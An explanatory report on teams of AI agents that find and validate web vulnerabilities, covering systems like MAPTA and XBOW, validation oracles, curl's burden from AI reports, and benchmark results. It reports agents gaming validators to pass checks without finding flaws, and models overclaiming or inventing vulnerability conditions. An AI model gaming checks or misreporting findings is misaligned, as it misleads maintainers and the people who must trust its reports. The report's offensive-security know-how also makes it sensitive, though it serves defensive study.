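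ZAP and Metasploit, another open-source security tool, exploited none of the 14 flaws. A lone GPT-4 agent given a description of each flaw did about 1.8 times as well as HPTSA over five attempts. HPTSA exploited nothing when run on either of two models with freely available weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Llama refused 31% of the time, and both models often repeated the same wrong approach.

An attempt with GPT-4 cost $4.39 on average, which comes to about $24 per success. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $75, assuming the expert spends an hour and a half exploring a site at $50 an hour. They caution that their figures for agents don't cover the full cost of a real attack.

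The researchers describe two of the flaws that the agents missed. One, in a ticket-reservation program, was at an address that neither the site nor its public documentation mentioned. The other, an SQL injection, was in an administration page that was hard to reach and had no visible input fields. The agents never found the place to attack in either case, so a better specialist agent wouldn't have helped. The researchers suggest making the agents search for hidden addresses more systematically.

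Zhu and colleagues published the paper in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, but their experiments used a GPT-4 model from early 2024. The results are good evidence that a team helped GPT-4, though much weaker evidence about whether current models need one.

### The roles in later teams

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) surveys the agent systems that researchers and hobbyists have built for penetration testing. Nearly all the teams have one agent that plans and another that carries out the plan, and many have a third that summarises long outputs. The names for these roles vary a lot, so for web testing it is easier to compare teams by four jobs: coordinator, worker, validator and session keeper.

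The coordinator tracks the team's overall progress and decides what happens next. In some teams the developer fixes the order of work in advance, which makes the system more predictable, but an early omission then affects every later step. Peng and colleagues found this problem in VulnBot, a system that gathers information, scans for flaws and then exploits them. If the first phase misses a page, the later phases can't make up for it. In other teams the coordinator chooses the next worker as results come in, which is more flexible but depends heavily on one agent's judgement.

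*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) presents MAPTA, an open-source team of agents whose coordinator can run tests itself or pass them to workers. Each worker has its own context, so the details of its attempts don't fill up the coordinator's. But all the workers share one isolated computer, so each can use the files, login cookies and test results that earlier workers left there.

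David and Gervais ran the whole team on ten popular open-source applications, with access to the source code. The coordinator used an average of 620,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per application, while the workers used between 413,000 and 7.3 million. MAPTA reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of the ten applications, and the runs cost an average of $3.67 per application. The researchers didn't run a single agent on the same applications, so the result doesn't show what the extra agents contributed.

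The validator checks a suspected flaw before anyone reports it. In MAPTA, a separate agent carries out the proposed attack and returns a pass or fail with evidence. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a team with two other kinds of checker. One reviews planned actions before the team carries them out, and removing it significantly harmed performance. The other criticises theories about where a flaw might be, and removing it mainly reduced how many flaws the team detected.

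The session keeper manages accounts and logins, a job for which Peng and colleagues have no category. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, explained in June that once developers get a first agent working, they soon have to deal with test mailboxes, password resets, locked accounts and agents that break each other's sessions.

Suppose two agents share an account and one of them tests the password reset. The other loses its session, gets a login screen for every page it requests, and may conclude that the pages are well protected. An agent that tests for IDOR with two accounts can make the opposite mistake. If it mixes up their cookies, it may report that a customer can see a stranger's order when the order is the customer's own.

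Handling logins doesn't necessarily need a model. HPTSA's developers put the login details into the prompts. MAPTA keeps cookies on the shared computer and lets the coordinator read messages sent to test addresses.

| Job | HPTSA | MAPTA, full team | Carlini's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A planner and a manager | One agent, which can also test | A short script |
| Worker | Six specialists | General workers | One run for each source file |
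| Validator | None; the researchers checked by hand | An agent that carries out the attack | A new run for each report |
| Session keeper | Login details in the prompts | A shared computer and access to test mailboxes | None |

### Carlini's file-by-file procedure

The last column describes a much simpler method. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, explained it to Thomas Ptacek, who retells it in his essay predicting a drastic change in exploit development. Carlini downloads a program's source code. He then runs a short script that goes through the files one by one and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for each file. In the prompt, he presents the task as a hacking contest and asks for an exploitable vulnerability somewhere in the project. The prompt is the same each time except for the name of the file to start from. Claude Code writes a report in each run.

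Carlini then gives every report to a new run of Claude Code, presents it as having just arrived from outside, and asks whether the flaw is exploitable. The new run starts without the hour of work that led to the report, so it should be less likely to favor the report's conclusion.

Ptacek gives two reasons why this works. A model's output varies from run to run, so each run is another chance to find a bug. The different starting files also send the runs along different paths through the code, which keeps them from all settling on the same obvious ideas. Even without a planner, this deals with both weaknesses of the early lone agent. A run that gets stuck on one kind of attack doesn't hold up the others, and no run has to keep track of the whole search because each one starts afresh.

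Ptacek reports that Anthropic's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini's scripts found an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system, so the method isn't limited to the memory errors that Ptacek mostly writes about.

Ptacek also puts the procedure's success rate at "almost 100%", a second-hand figure from a company that sells the model. It presumably means that nearly all the reports that passed the second run were real, and it doesn't measure how many flaws the procedure missed. It also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's Firefox results, where Mozilla confirmed only about a fifth of the reports, although Anthropic may have worked differently there.

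The greatest limitation for bounty hunting is that the procedure needs source code. A hunter testing a commercial site from outside has no list of files to go through. They could repeat the request for every page or feature, but a person or program would first have to find those pages, which is where HPTSA failed. The runs also don't share their findings, so they will report some flaws several times and may miss attacks that combine two weaknesses.

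A friend Ptacek consulted at a large vendor was not convinced that such a simple method would remain the best one. The friend thought that people who could add formal methods and program-analysis tools to the agents would still have the advantage in the future. Ptacek had also expected to need such tools, until he heard what Carlini was doing.

### Teams against single agents

The best test of whether a team outperforms a single agent would give both the same model, web targets and budget. Nobody appears to have published one yet. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compares the two on equal budgets, but for general tasks. On 80 tasks in a simulated online shop, a single agent scored 0.245 out of 1 and a version with an added critic scored 0.267, a difference that could be due to chance. Shopping tasks are also a poor substitute for hacking because they don't require searching a whole site for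 a flaw that may not exist.

Security researchers have compared teams and single agents less strictly, mostly on a benchmark that XBOW released. The benchmark has 104 small web applications with deliberate flaws. Each hides a piece of text that an agent can reach only by exploiting those flaws.

MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 challenges, or 76.9%. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) compares this with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which averaged 67.3% with the same model, GPT-5. The paper treats the 9.6-point difference as a sign of what a specialised design may add, and lists multiple agents among MAPTA's features. But David and Gervais explain that MAPTA's coordinator worked alone on this benchmark because the applications were simple enough for one agent, so teamwork can't account for the difference. Some of it may come from reasoning effort, which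 was set to high for MAPTA and medium for Codex.

Codex also solved more applications when it was run twice. It solved 70 on each pass, and 59 of those were the same, for a total of 81, one more than MAPTA. Two passes cost more than MAPTA's one, so this isn't an equal comparison either, but the result fits Ptacek's explanation of why repeated runs are useful.

Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source systems on 22 of the XBOW applications, all with the same DeepSeek model. Each system had two attempts at each application and earned more points for harder ones, up to 130 in total. Three of the systems worked in practice as single agents. All three finished in the top six, and they averaged 67 points, while the other ten, which worked as teams, averaged 51. Two ordinary coding agents with short prompts scored 72 and 69, outscoring nine of the 13 specialised systems.

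The teams' scores ranged from 18 to 88, and Peng and colleagues read the logs to find out why. One system had three planners, which gave the same worker conflicting advice. In another, the worker told the planner too little about its failures, so the planner kept assigning nearly identical tasks. In a third, the planner proposed two options each time, but the agent in charge often just took the one with the higher rating.

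The winner, CTFSOLVER, avoids most of these problems because its agents hardly communicate. One agent explores the site and makes suggestions. Several identical agents then pursue different suggestions in parallel, and the system can stop the rest when one succeeds. This resembles Carlini's procedure, with suggestions about a live site in place of source files. The runner-up, LuaN1ao, scored 83 with agents that cooperate closely, but they rely on a shared, structured record of their tasks and findings rather than on messages.

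These results make it hard to argue that a team is better simply because it is a team, but they may underestimate what teams can do. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) points out that many test targets have only one relevant flaw or a very narrow route to it, so testing on them doesn't show whether an agent can explore a large system and choose where to look. HPTSA's planner, for example, would have little to do on a site with three pages.

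### What better models replace, and what teams still add

Better models have removed much of the need for specialist roles and detailed instructions. Dhakal and colleagues ran the same plain version of Codex with three successive models. It averaged 67.3% on the XBOW benchmark with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The newer models had larger budgets, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 applications within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents each. Some of these gains could come from the public benchmark being in the newer models' training data.

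Prompts about security testing didn't help even with the oldest of the three. Codex solved between 58 and 68 applications per pass with them, down from 70 without them.

Reference documents have become less useful too. Removing them cut HPTSA's successes by about half, but when Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six newer systems, three improved significantly. One rose from 42 points to 57. The documents the systems looked up often didn't match the target and misled the agents. They still helped when they contained a tested attack for a specific published vulnerability.

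Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, argue that developers divided work into roles because older models couldn't follow long instructions reliably. The five systems they tested on the XBOW benchmark scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The range shrank modestly, from 12 points to nine, although the change looks larger when the range is measured as a share of the lowest score. All five did worse with GPT-5 than plain Codex did in the other study, even though Deng and colleagues counted the best of three tries. The two groups used different set-ups, so the exact size of that gap means little.

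As models improve, developers have begun to remove parts of their systems. In August, PentesterLab (2026) described how Winfunc had used two open models to find six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX. Earlier versions of Winfunc's system needed detailed instructions for tracing data through the code and reviewing possible flaws. Winfunc is removing those instructions because current models can do much more of this work themselves. It has kept the software that assigns jobs, removes duplicates and validates findings.

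Those remaining parts help with problems that a better model doesn't automatically solve. One is the size of the target. ARTEMIS, the agent team in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, starts a new agent in the background whenever a scan turns up something interesting, and may run several at once. One of the human testers noticed a vulnerable server but never returned to it, though others went on to report it. A very capable single agent could keep better track of such leads than that tester did, but it would still have to follow them one at a time.

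The agents that investigated leads were the largest part of ARTEMIS's costs, ahead of the supervisor and the module that sorted the findings. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour and another cost $59, but they found similar numbers of vulnerabilities.

Long searches also remain difficult. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by the five systems, three of which were teams. In 18% of the failures the agents forgot something they had discovered, such as a password, and in 16% they committed too early to one line of attack. HPTSA was supposed to fix these same weaknesses, so dividing the work had evidently not eliminated them. Deng and colleagues think agents need a way to estimate how hard a task is before spending effort on it, and they built a system that does this. It solved up to 91% of the XBOW applications with Claude Opus 4.5. Plain Codex later matched that with GPT-5.5,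 but most of these applications take only one to three steps, so they are a weak test of long searches.

A written record outside the model can help with the forgetting. PentesterLab reports that the security company Securifera stores scans, failed attempts and possible attacks separately and lets its agent look them up when needed. Peng and colleagues saw the benefit in one system that added its saved notes to every request and combined several flaws into a working attack on an application where most other systems got stuck. A single agent can use such a record too, but it is nearly essential for a team.

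Independent checking is probably the most durable reason to use more than one agent. Winfunc kept its validation when it removed other parts, and even Carlini's simple procedure has a separate checking run. The checker needs a fresh context and some evidence beyond the first agent's claim, but it doesn't need a different model or a special personality.

Dividing the work too strictly can also cause a team to miss bugs. *ChainAgent* (2026) describes a system that looks for chains of flaws in web applications written in PHP. In one experiment, its developers made it finish searching for individual flaws before it started planning how to combine them, and it missed parts of some chains. For example, the planner might work out that a flaw in the file-upload page would be serious if an attacker could first log in as an editor. If the system can still search for flaws, it can look specifically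 for a way to do that, but if another agent has already handed over a final list, the planner can only use the flaws on it.

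## Which findings a machine can confirm by itself

A validator is only as reliable as the test it applies. In Carlini's checking run, a fresh copy of the model judges the finding again, while MAPTA's validator carries out the attack and checks the result. The strictest test is an oracle, which determines whether a suspected flaw is real without relying on the model that reported it.

Oracles matter because agents can suspect flaws much faster than people can check them. If a person needs 15 minutes for each suspicion, 10,000 of them take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. If an oracle checks the suspicions, the person only has to check the oracle. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system in which people review each oracle once per kind of attack and each test environment once per configuration of the target, so the number of suspected flaws can then grow without adding to the reviewers' work.

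### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Suppose a team of agents records 10,000 suspicious behaviours, of which 50 are real flaws. A checker that confirms 90% of the real flaws will confirm 45. If it also wrongly confirms 1% of the other 9,950 behaviours, it adds about 100 false reports, so only about 31% of its reports are true.

| Harmless behaviours wrongly passed | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
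|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 995 | 4% |
| 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 1 | 98% |

In general, if p is the share of suspicions that are real, c the share of real flaws the checker catches, and f the share of harmless behaviours it wrongly passes, then

share of reports that are true = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Catching more of the real flaws barely helps. If a checker caught all 50 but still wrongly passed 1% of the rest, only 33% of its reports would be correct. Reports are also less reliable when the software has fewer flaws. If earlier hunters had already removed 45 of the 50, only 4% of the original checker's reports would be correct. Bounty hunters mostly work on sites that other people have already searched, so they need an unusually strict checker.

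Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW's agents, made this argument in his talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He said that asking a language model whether a flaw is real gives very high rates of false positives, and that letting the model run commands doesn't solve the problem. In one of his examples, an agent made an error with quotation marks, read the password file on its own machine, and mistook it for the server's.

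### Evidence that ordinary code can check

XBOW requires the agent to supply evidence, which ordinary, non-AI code then checks. The simplest evidence is a marker, a long random string that the testers hide somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to reach. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in, because it couldn't have guessed it.

A program can confirm XSS without a marker. The agent submits a web address, and the program opens it in a browser and checks that a pop-up with an agreed message appears on the target's site. A similar check works for open redirects, which are flaws that let a link to a trusted site send the visitor to a site the attacker picked. The browser must start on the target's site and finish on one that XBOW owns.

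Cache poisoning takes more steps to confirm. Many sites store copies of their pages to serve them faster, and an attacker may be able to get an error page stored in place of a good one. XBOW's program sends the normal request ten times to learn what the page usually looks like. It then sends an altered request, which should produce an error, and repeats the normal request to see whether it now returns the error. It does this on a separate copy of the page so real visitors don't get the error.

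Whether these checks work on a stranger's site depends on who has to prepare them.

| Flaw | Check with the owner's help | Check without it |
|---|---|---|
| XSS | Not needed | A browser shows the agreed message |
| Open redirect | Not needed | A browser ends up on the tester's site |
| Cache poisoning | Not needed | A normal request returns the stored error |
| SQL injection | The agent returns a marker from the database | The database pauses on command |
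| Reading files or running commands on the server | The agent returns a marker from the server's disk | Rougher signs, such as the contents of a familiar system file |
| SSRF | The agent returns a marker from an internal server | Rougher signs, such as a request arriving from the target's server |
| Seeing administrators' data | The agent returns a marker from an administrators' page | None by this method |
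| Seeing another user's data | The agent returns a marker from that user's private profile | The same, if the tester can open both accounts |

For bug bounties, Dolan-Gavitt recommends the checks for XSS, open redirects and cache poisoning. He says the rougher checks for SQL injection, SSRF and server access can also work, but produce somewhat more false positives.

To check for SQL injection by timing, the agent supplies one request that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five, and XBOW's code measures the difference. But a busy server can also be slow by chance. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes an agent that suspected SQL injection in Z-Push, a program for synchronising phones with mail servers. XBOW's system compared the timed requests with harmless ones and reported the flaw only once the delays were consistent.

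A stricter check also rejects more real flaws. To prove that it can read files, an agent might supply a request that returns one well-known system file. That is easy to do but easy to get wrong, as the agent with the quotation marks showed. XBOW could instead require a small program that fetches any file by name. Few false claims would pass this check, but an agent that had found a real flaw might fail to write the program.

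### How agents get past the checks

Dolan-Gavitt found that agents often satisfied a check without finding a flaw, because cheating was easier. One version of the XSS validator didn't check what kind of address it received, so an agent gave it one that made the browser show the message without involving any website. In another version, the developers had switched off the protection that keeps websites separate in a browser, and the model found that it could rewrite the browser's history. The developers had to find and fix each gap.

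Markers are harder to cheat, but they only prove that the agent got in. When XBOW ran its agents on applications with factory-set passwords, many of the "solves" came from logging in as the administrator. Some home storage devices are also designed to let their users read every file. An agent that returns a marker from such a device has proved that it can read the file, which the owner already knew was possible. Dolan-Gavitt calls this a kind of false positive, so by his own account the "zero" in his title refers only to reports of behaviour that isn't real.

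Two newer studies suggest that the important thing is who decides what counts as success. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can be led to introduce vulnerabilities, and uses attack programs written for those particular flaws as its oracle. The researchers repeated 100 of the oracle's positive verdicts by hand on fresh copies of the software, and all 100 were right. (With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

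In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. They set up a local copy of each application, wrote an attack for each flaw, and ran it. When the researchers checked the reports by hand, they still found many false positives, partly because some reports didn't hold in the context of the application. The agents ran their attacks, as the oracle in *MOSAIC-Bench* did, but they also chose what the attacks were supposed to prove.

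### Searching at scale with markers

XBOW tested its approach on Docker Hub, a public library of about 25 million ready-to-run software packages. A program collected basic facts about the packages, and a language model picked those that looked like mature web applications. XBOW then planted markers and attacked each application 100 times for each of four groups of flaws: XSS, SSRF, SQL injection (if there was a database), and reading files or running commands.

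By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports. XSS made up 52% of the reported flaws, but this share is weak evidence of how common XSS is in the applications XBOW tested, because it looked mainly for flaws it could confirm automatically.

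The agents had the source code and XBOW controlled every server. A bounty hunter on a commercial site usually has neither advantage.

### When someone has to state the rule

Markers work for flaws that let an attacker read data, but they don't directly detect integrity violations, in which an attacker changes data. If a customer can change the delivery address on a stranger's order, for example, the site doesn't return a secret string that would confirm the flaw.

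A program can detect a forbidden change to an order by comparing the order before and after the attack, but someone has to tell it which change is forbidden. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) does this for known flaws, with separate tests for unauthorised reads and writes. The read tests look for markers, and the write tests check the database. The researchers rejected the common shortcut of comparing two users' responses and raising an alarm if they are similar enough, because it depends on a fixed threshold and produces false positives. They also had to keep the tests from interfering with one another, because a test that deletes an order can make the next test fail if it needs the same order.

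Those researchers knew what each application should forbid because they started from known flaws. A bug hunter looking for new flaws often doesn't know this. In the free-delivery example, a program can easily confirm that the trick works, but not that the shop would object to it.

People sometimes get round this by deciding what should be private before the agent starts. XBOW's staff, for example, planted markers by hand in Redmine, a project management program, where they knew a particular user shouldn't see them. The agent then found a way past Redmine's permission checks, and the machine confirmed the flaw.

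In *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"* (2026), Alvaro Muñoz of XBOW describes how long that decision can take. His team found an interface that returned more data than they expected, but there was no documentation of how much it should return. They read public documents and asked around for about an hour before they were reasonably confident that it was a flaw.

### XBOW's model-written rules

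XBOW has tried to automate this judgement too. Muñoz writes that its first validator for IDOR listed arguments for and against a finding being a vulnerability, and then decided. This worked better than he expected, but the model had no information about how the application was supposed to behave.

XBOW then added agents that log in under different roles, use the application normally without attacking it, and record what each role can and can't do. The validator compares each suspected flaw with these records to check whether it crosses a boundary between roles. Muñoz says false positives dropped significantly, but he gives no figures, and his company sells the product.

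His colleague Suzanne Ciccone writes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (2026) that most of XBOW's checks still use fixed code, but validators for complex business logic flaws use a generated threat model. A threat model describes who might attack the application and what it should prevent. She advises buyers of any such system to ask whether the validator relies on the same AI model that proposed the finding, but she doesn't say whether XBOW's own business logic validators do.

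A threat model can contain the same mistake as the finding. For example, at an accounting firm where all the staff share all the clients, an agent might notice that Priya can open invoices for Tom's clients, assume that she shouldn't, and report an IDOR. If the same language model wrote the threat model, the threat model may contain the same assumption, and the validator would then confirm the false finding.

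Watching normal use should prevent that mistake, since the observing agents will see Tom's clients in Priya's ordinary menu. But it can lead the validator to make the opposite mistake and reject a correct report. If a bug puts another firm's invoices in the same menu, the observers may record that as normal too. They learn what the application allows, which matches what the owner wants only if the application has no such bug.

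A second checker helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. In the invented case of 10,000 behaviours, suppose a second checker passes every real flaw and wrongly passes 1% of harmless behaviours. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, only 0.01% of harmless behaviours get past both, and 98% of the final reports are true. If it repeats half of the first checker's mistakes, only 47% of the final reports are true.

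Models seem prone to inventing rules. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the developer defnull complains that AI often ignores a program's implied threat model and makes up conditions under which harmless behaviour would be dangerous. In defnull's experience, this happens most when someone asks for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones.

XBOW argues that smarter models will still need outside validation, because even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to the facts. That is true of a model that only reads text, but an agent with a browser can observe a pop-up as well as any script can. Dolan-Gavitt, more cautiously, said that models might learn to check themselves, as Google's and OpenAI's had recently done on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By May 2026 XBOW was testing Anthropic's Mythos, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models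 still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes XBOW's verdict that the model was "good, but less powerful, at validating exploits". XBOW would lose some of its business if models could validate exploits alone.

### Heelan's two conditions

The security researcher Sean Heelan describes what it would take to "industrialise" attack work in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He means that an organisation's results would depend on how many tokens it could buy and not on how many hackers it employed. He thinks a task needs to meet two conditions:

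- An agent can search the space of possible solutions without human help. It needs somewhere to work, suitable tools, and enough ability to make sensible decisions as it goes.
- The agent can verify a solution quickly and accurately, again without a person.

Heelan tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to turn it into working attacks under six sets of restrictions. The models produced more than 40 different attacks. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets and Opus 4.5 under four. GPT-5.2's successful run under the hardest set took just over three hours and cost about $50.

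Verification was simple. In some tests, the JavaScript program had no normal way to open a network connection, so a connection to Heelan's listening program showed that the attack had worked. He cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome or Firefox.

Open-source web applications can meet both conditions for several classes of flaw. Anyone can run a private copy, attack it as often as they like, and reset it when it breaks. XBOW searched this way, making a hundred attempts at each Docker Hub application and using markers to verify the results.

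On a live commercial site, verification can still work well for XSS and fairly well for SQL injection, but searching is harder because there is only one copy of the site and it belongs to someone else. Heelan adds that industrialisation may be harder when an agent has to search in the real environment and one wrong action can end the search for good. He is thinking mainly of intruders whom a company detects and throws out. A bounty hunter's agent has permission to be there, but it will also have to stop if it deletes customers' orders or gets its accounts locked.

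Ciccone says XBOW reduces this risk by having a second model judge every step and by slowing down when the site shows signs of strain. XBOW's timing check for SQL injection avoids copying or changing any data. These precautions rule out some attempts that an agent could make on a private copy of the site.

An agent with two accounts can search for IDOR and confirm that one account sees the other's data, but it can't always confirm that this access is forbidden. Business logic flaws are more often impossible for an agent to confirm by itself, although some sites state their rules on the page. If a voucher is marked "single use" and an agent uses it twice, the agent can confirm the flaw with little need to ask the shop.

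Agents may still find flaws that fail Heelan's conditions, but people have to spend time on each one. That can be worthwhile. IDOR reports earned an average of $1,265 in HackerOne's figures. If a hunter spent an hour on each suspicion, as Muñoz's team did, and one in five was valid, five hours of checking would earn about that much. But the hunter couldn't earn a hundred times more by running a hundred times as many agents, because each suspicion would still take an hour to check.

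### What unchecked reports cost curl

When finders don't check their reports, the recipient has to. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has documented this burden in unusual detail. Curl's flaws differ in kind from a website's, but the work of judging a report is similar.

In *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, Stenberg reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours that week. Some described real bugs, but after a good deal of work his team concluded that none was a vulnerability. When he closed the bounty, he wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he was trying to reduce "terror reporting".

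By April his account had changed. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says junk reports stopped being a problem in March, when curl returned to HackerOne after a short time away. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, at least as high as before the flood of AI reports.

Ending the bounty may have helped, since people could no longer earn money from curl by filing junk reports. But when Stenberg asked other open-source maintainers, people from dozens of projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. In *New problem*, the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen's report on the change, he said the main reason was better tools.

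The better reports created more work. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg says curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He had to verify each claim and judge its importance. If the bug was real, he also had to write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared, and explain it to the public. He was already working more than 50 hours a week. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest.

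The reports weren't all about trivial flaws. In early October, Stenberg wrote on his blog that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was of high severity, only the third such vulnerability that curl had published since 2021, and the team brought the release forward because of it.

Stenberg's posts also describe a model checking its own findings. In May someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's source code. The model rechecked every suspected flaw against the code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's security team spent hours on the five and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the other was an ordinary bug. In most of these cases the model had read the code correctly but was wrong about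 what curl guarantees to its users.

A larger test came in November, when Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. The number of vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as one. Of the other four reports, three weren't bugs, and one had the issue backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

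## What controlled tests show

In controlled tests, researchers can count the flaws that agents miss, because they choose applications with flaws they already know about. Curl's maintainers can count the false reports they receive, but not the missed flaws. Published test scores range from zero to more than 90%, partly because some models are better than others. The scores also depend heavily on how much information researchers give the agent.

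In a test on a shop website with the order-number flaw, the agent might get a report that describes the flaw and have to produce a working attack. It might know only that the site has a flaw somewhere. Or it might get the shop's domain and have to search without knowing whether there is anything to find. Bounty hunters nearly always search without knowing this, but most published scores come from tests that give more help.

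### Exploiting a described flaw

For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt old versions of 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. The rebuilding was most of the work and took up to tens of hours per flaw, partly because the original bounty reports often left out steps.

In the "Exploit" task, the agent gets the bounty report, the source code, a running copy of the system, and a program that checks the attack. One flaw, an IDOR in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a customer delete another customer's project. The agent received one customer's login and the ID of a project belonging to another. It passed if the project disappeared and the same attack failed on a repaired copy of Lunary.

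The best of the eight agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and exploited 27 of the 40 flaws (67.5%), with up to three attempts per flaw. The worst exploited 13.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a test built by some of the HPTSA researchers, gives agents less help. It uses 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, all published in May and June 2024. The agents don't get the source code. In one version they get the short public description of the flaw, and they pass if they achieve any of eight results, such as logging in as the administrator, changing the database or making the site unavailable.

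Agents running on GPT-4o exploited up to 25% of the flaws in five attempts when given descriptions of them. The paper's results section reports that figure, but its introduction reports 13% for the same setting, so the true score is uncertain.

### Finding a flaw that is known to exist

BountyBench's "Detect" task uses the same 40 flaws without the reports. The agent still gets the source code, the running copy and any logins it needs. It passes if it finds and exploits any of the listed flaws in that version of the system. The Claude 3.7 agent that had exploited 27 flaws found two (5%), and a GPT-4.1 agent that had exploited 22 found none. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model did best, finding five (12.5%). The bounties for those five flaws totaled $3,720, about an eighth of the largest bounty in the collection.

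Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the agents only the type of flaw, such as "authorisation bypass". This nearly doubled the total value of what the eight agents found, from $9,700 to $18,705. The standard list of weakness types has fewer than 1,000 entries, so the researchers suggest that someone could run an agent once for each type. This would take HPTSA's idea of specialists to an extreme, but it would multiply the cost, and each run that looked for the wrong type could produce a false report.

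CVE-Bench also has a version without descriptions of the flaws, where the GPT-4o agents succeeded on up to 13% of them. One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the researchers had chosen. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through a different SQL injection flaw, in the login form. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents often concentrate on login forms, which works well if the form is vulnerable but otherwise leaves them little time for the rest of the site.

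Agents tested on XBOW's 104 small applications are also told that a flaw exists. XBOW's founder describes the first test, from August 2024, in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024). XBOW paid penetration-testing firms to write the applications, then hired five testers from such firms and gave them 40 hours to solve as many as they could.

| Who | Share of the 104 solved |
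|---|---|
| All five testers combined | 87.5% |
| The most senior tester | 85% |
| XBOW's system | 85% |
| The second-best tester | 59% |

XBOW's system took 28 minutes, or 16 seconds per application, so it must have attacked many of them at the same time. The testers had a limit of 40 hours, so we don't know how long the senior tester needed to reach 85%. But the comparison does show how fast agents can work in parallel. XBOW beat every tester on the easy and medium applications, but the senior tester beat it on the hardest ones. De Moor says most real vulnerabilities are like those in the easier applications, but he gives no data for this, and he was selling the system.

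A later test, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, used ten practice sites based on real break-ins, with flaws that had been worth a lot of money. Wiz Research, a cloud security company, and Irregular, which tests AI models, built the sites. The challenges included an airline's exposed customer data, a bank's leaked memory file and a logistics company's XSS flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine when pointed at one site at a time. Six of them cost less than $1 per success, including failed attempts, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

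Eight of the original flaws had a known bounty, for a total of $92,300. The agents solved seven of them, worth $80,300, or 87% of the total. This result is very different from that on BountyBench's Detect task, although the models were only about half a year newer. High-value flaws can evidently be easy to exploit once somebody has pointed an agent at the right website and told it there is something to find.

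### How much of the difficulty is in the search

To find a flaw unaided, an agent has to locate it and then exploit it. As a rough approximation,

share found unaided = share located × share exploited once located.

If an agent succeeds as often on bugs it locates itself as on bugs described to it, dividing its unaided success rate by its success rate with a description gives the share of bugs it could locate. For the Claude 3.7 agent, that share is 5 / 67.5, or about 7%.

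Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures for this comparison in *CyberEvolver*. They ran four openly available models on version 2.1 of CVE-Bench, with and without descriptions. One set-up was a plain agent that made 16 independent attempts. Another was CyberEvolver, which also had up to 16 attempts but rewrote its own scaffold after failures. It summarised what went wrong, produced several altered versions of itself, and continued with the most promising ones. They also ran T-Agent, a version of HPTSA's team.

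| Test and set-up | With a description | Without one | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 5% | 7% |
| BountyBench, Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 26% |
| CVE-Bench, best results with GPT-4o | 25% | 13% | 52% |
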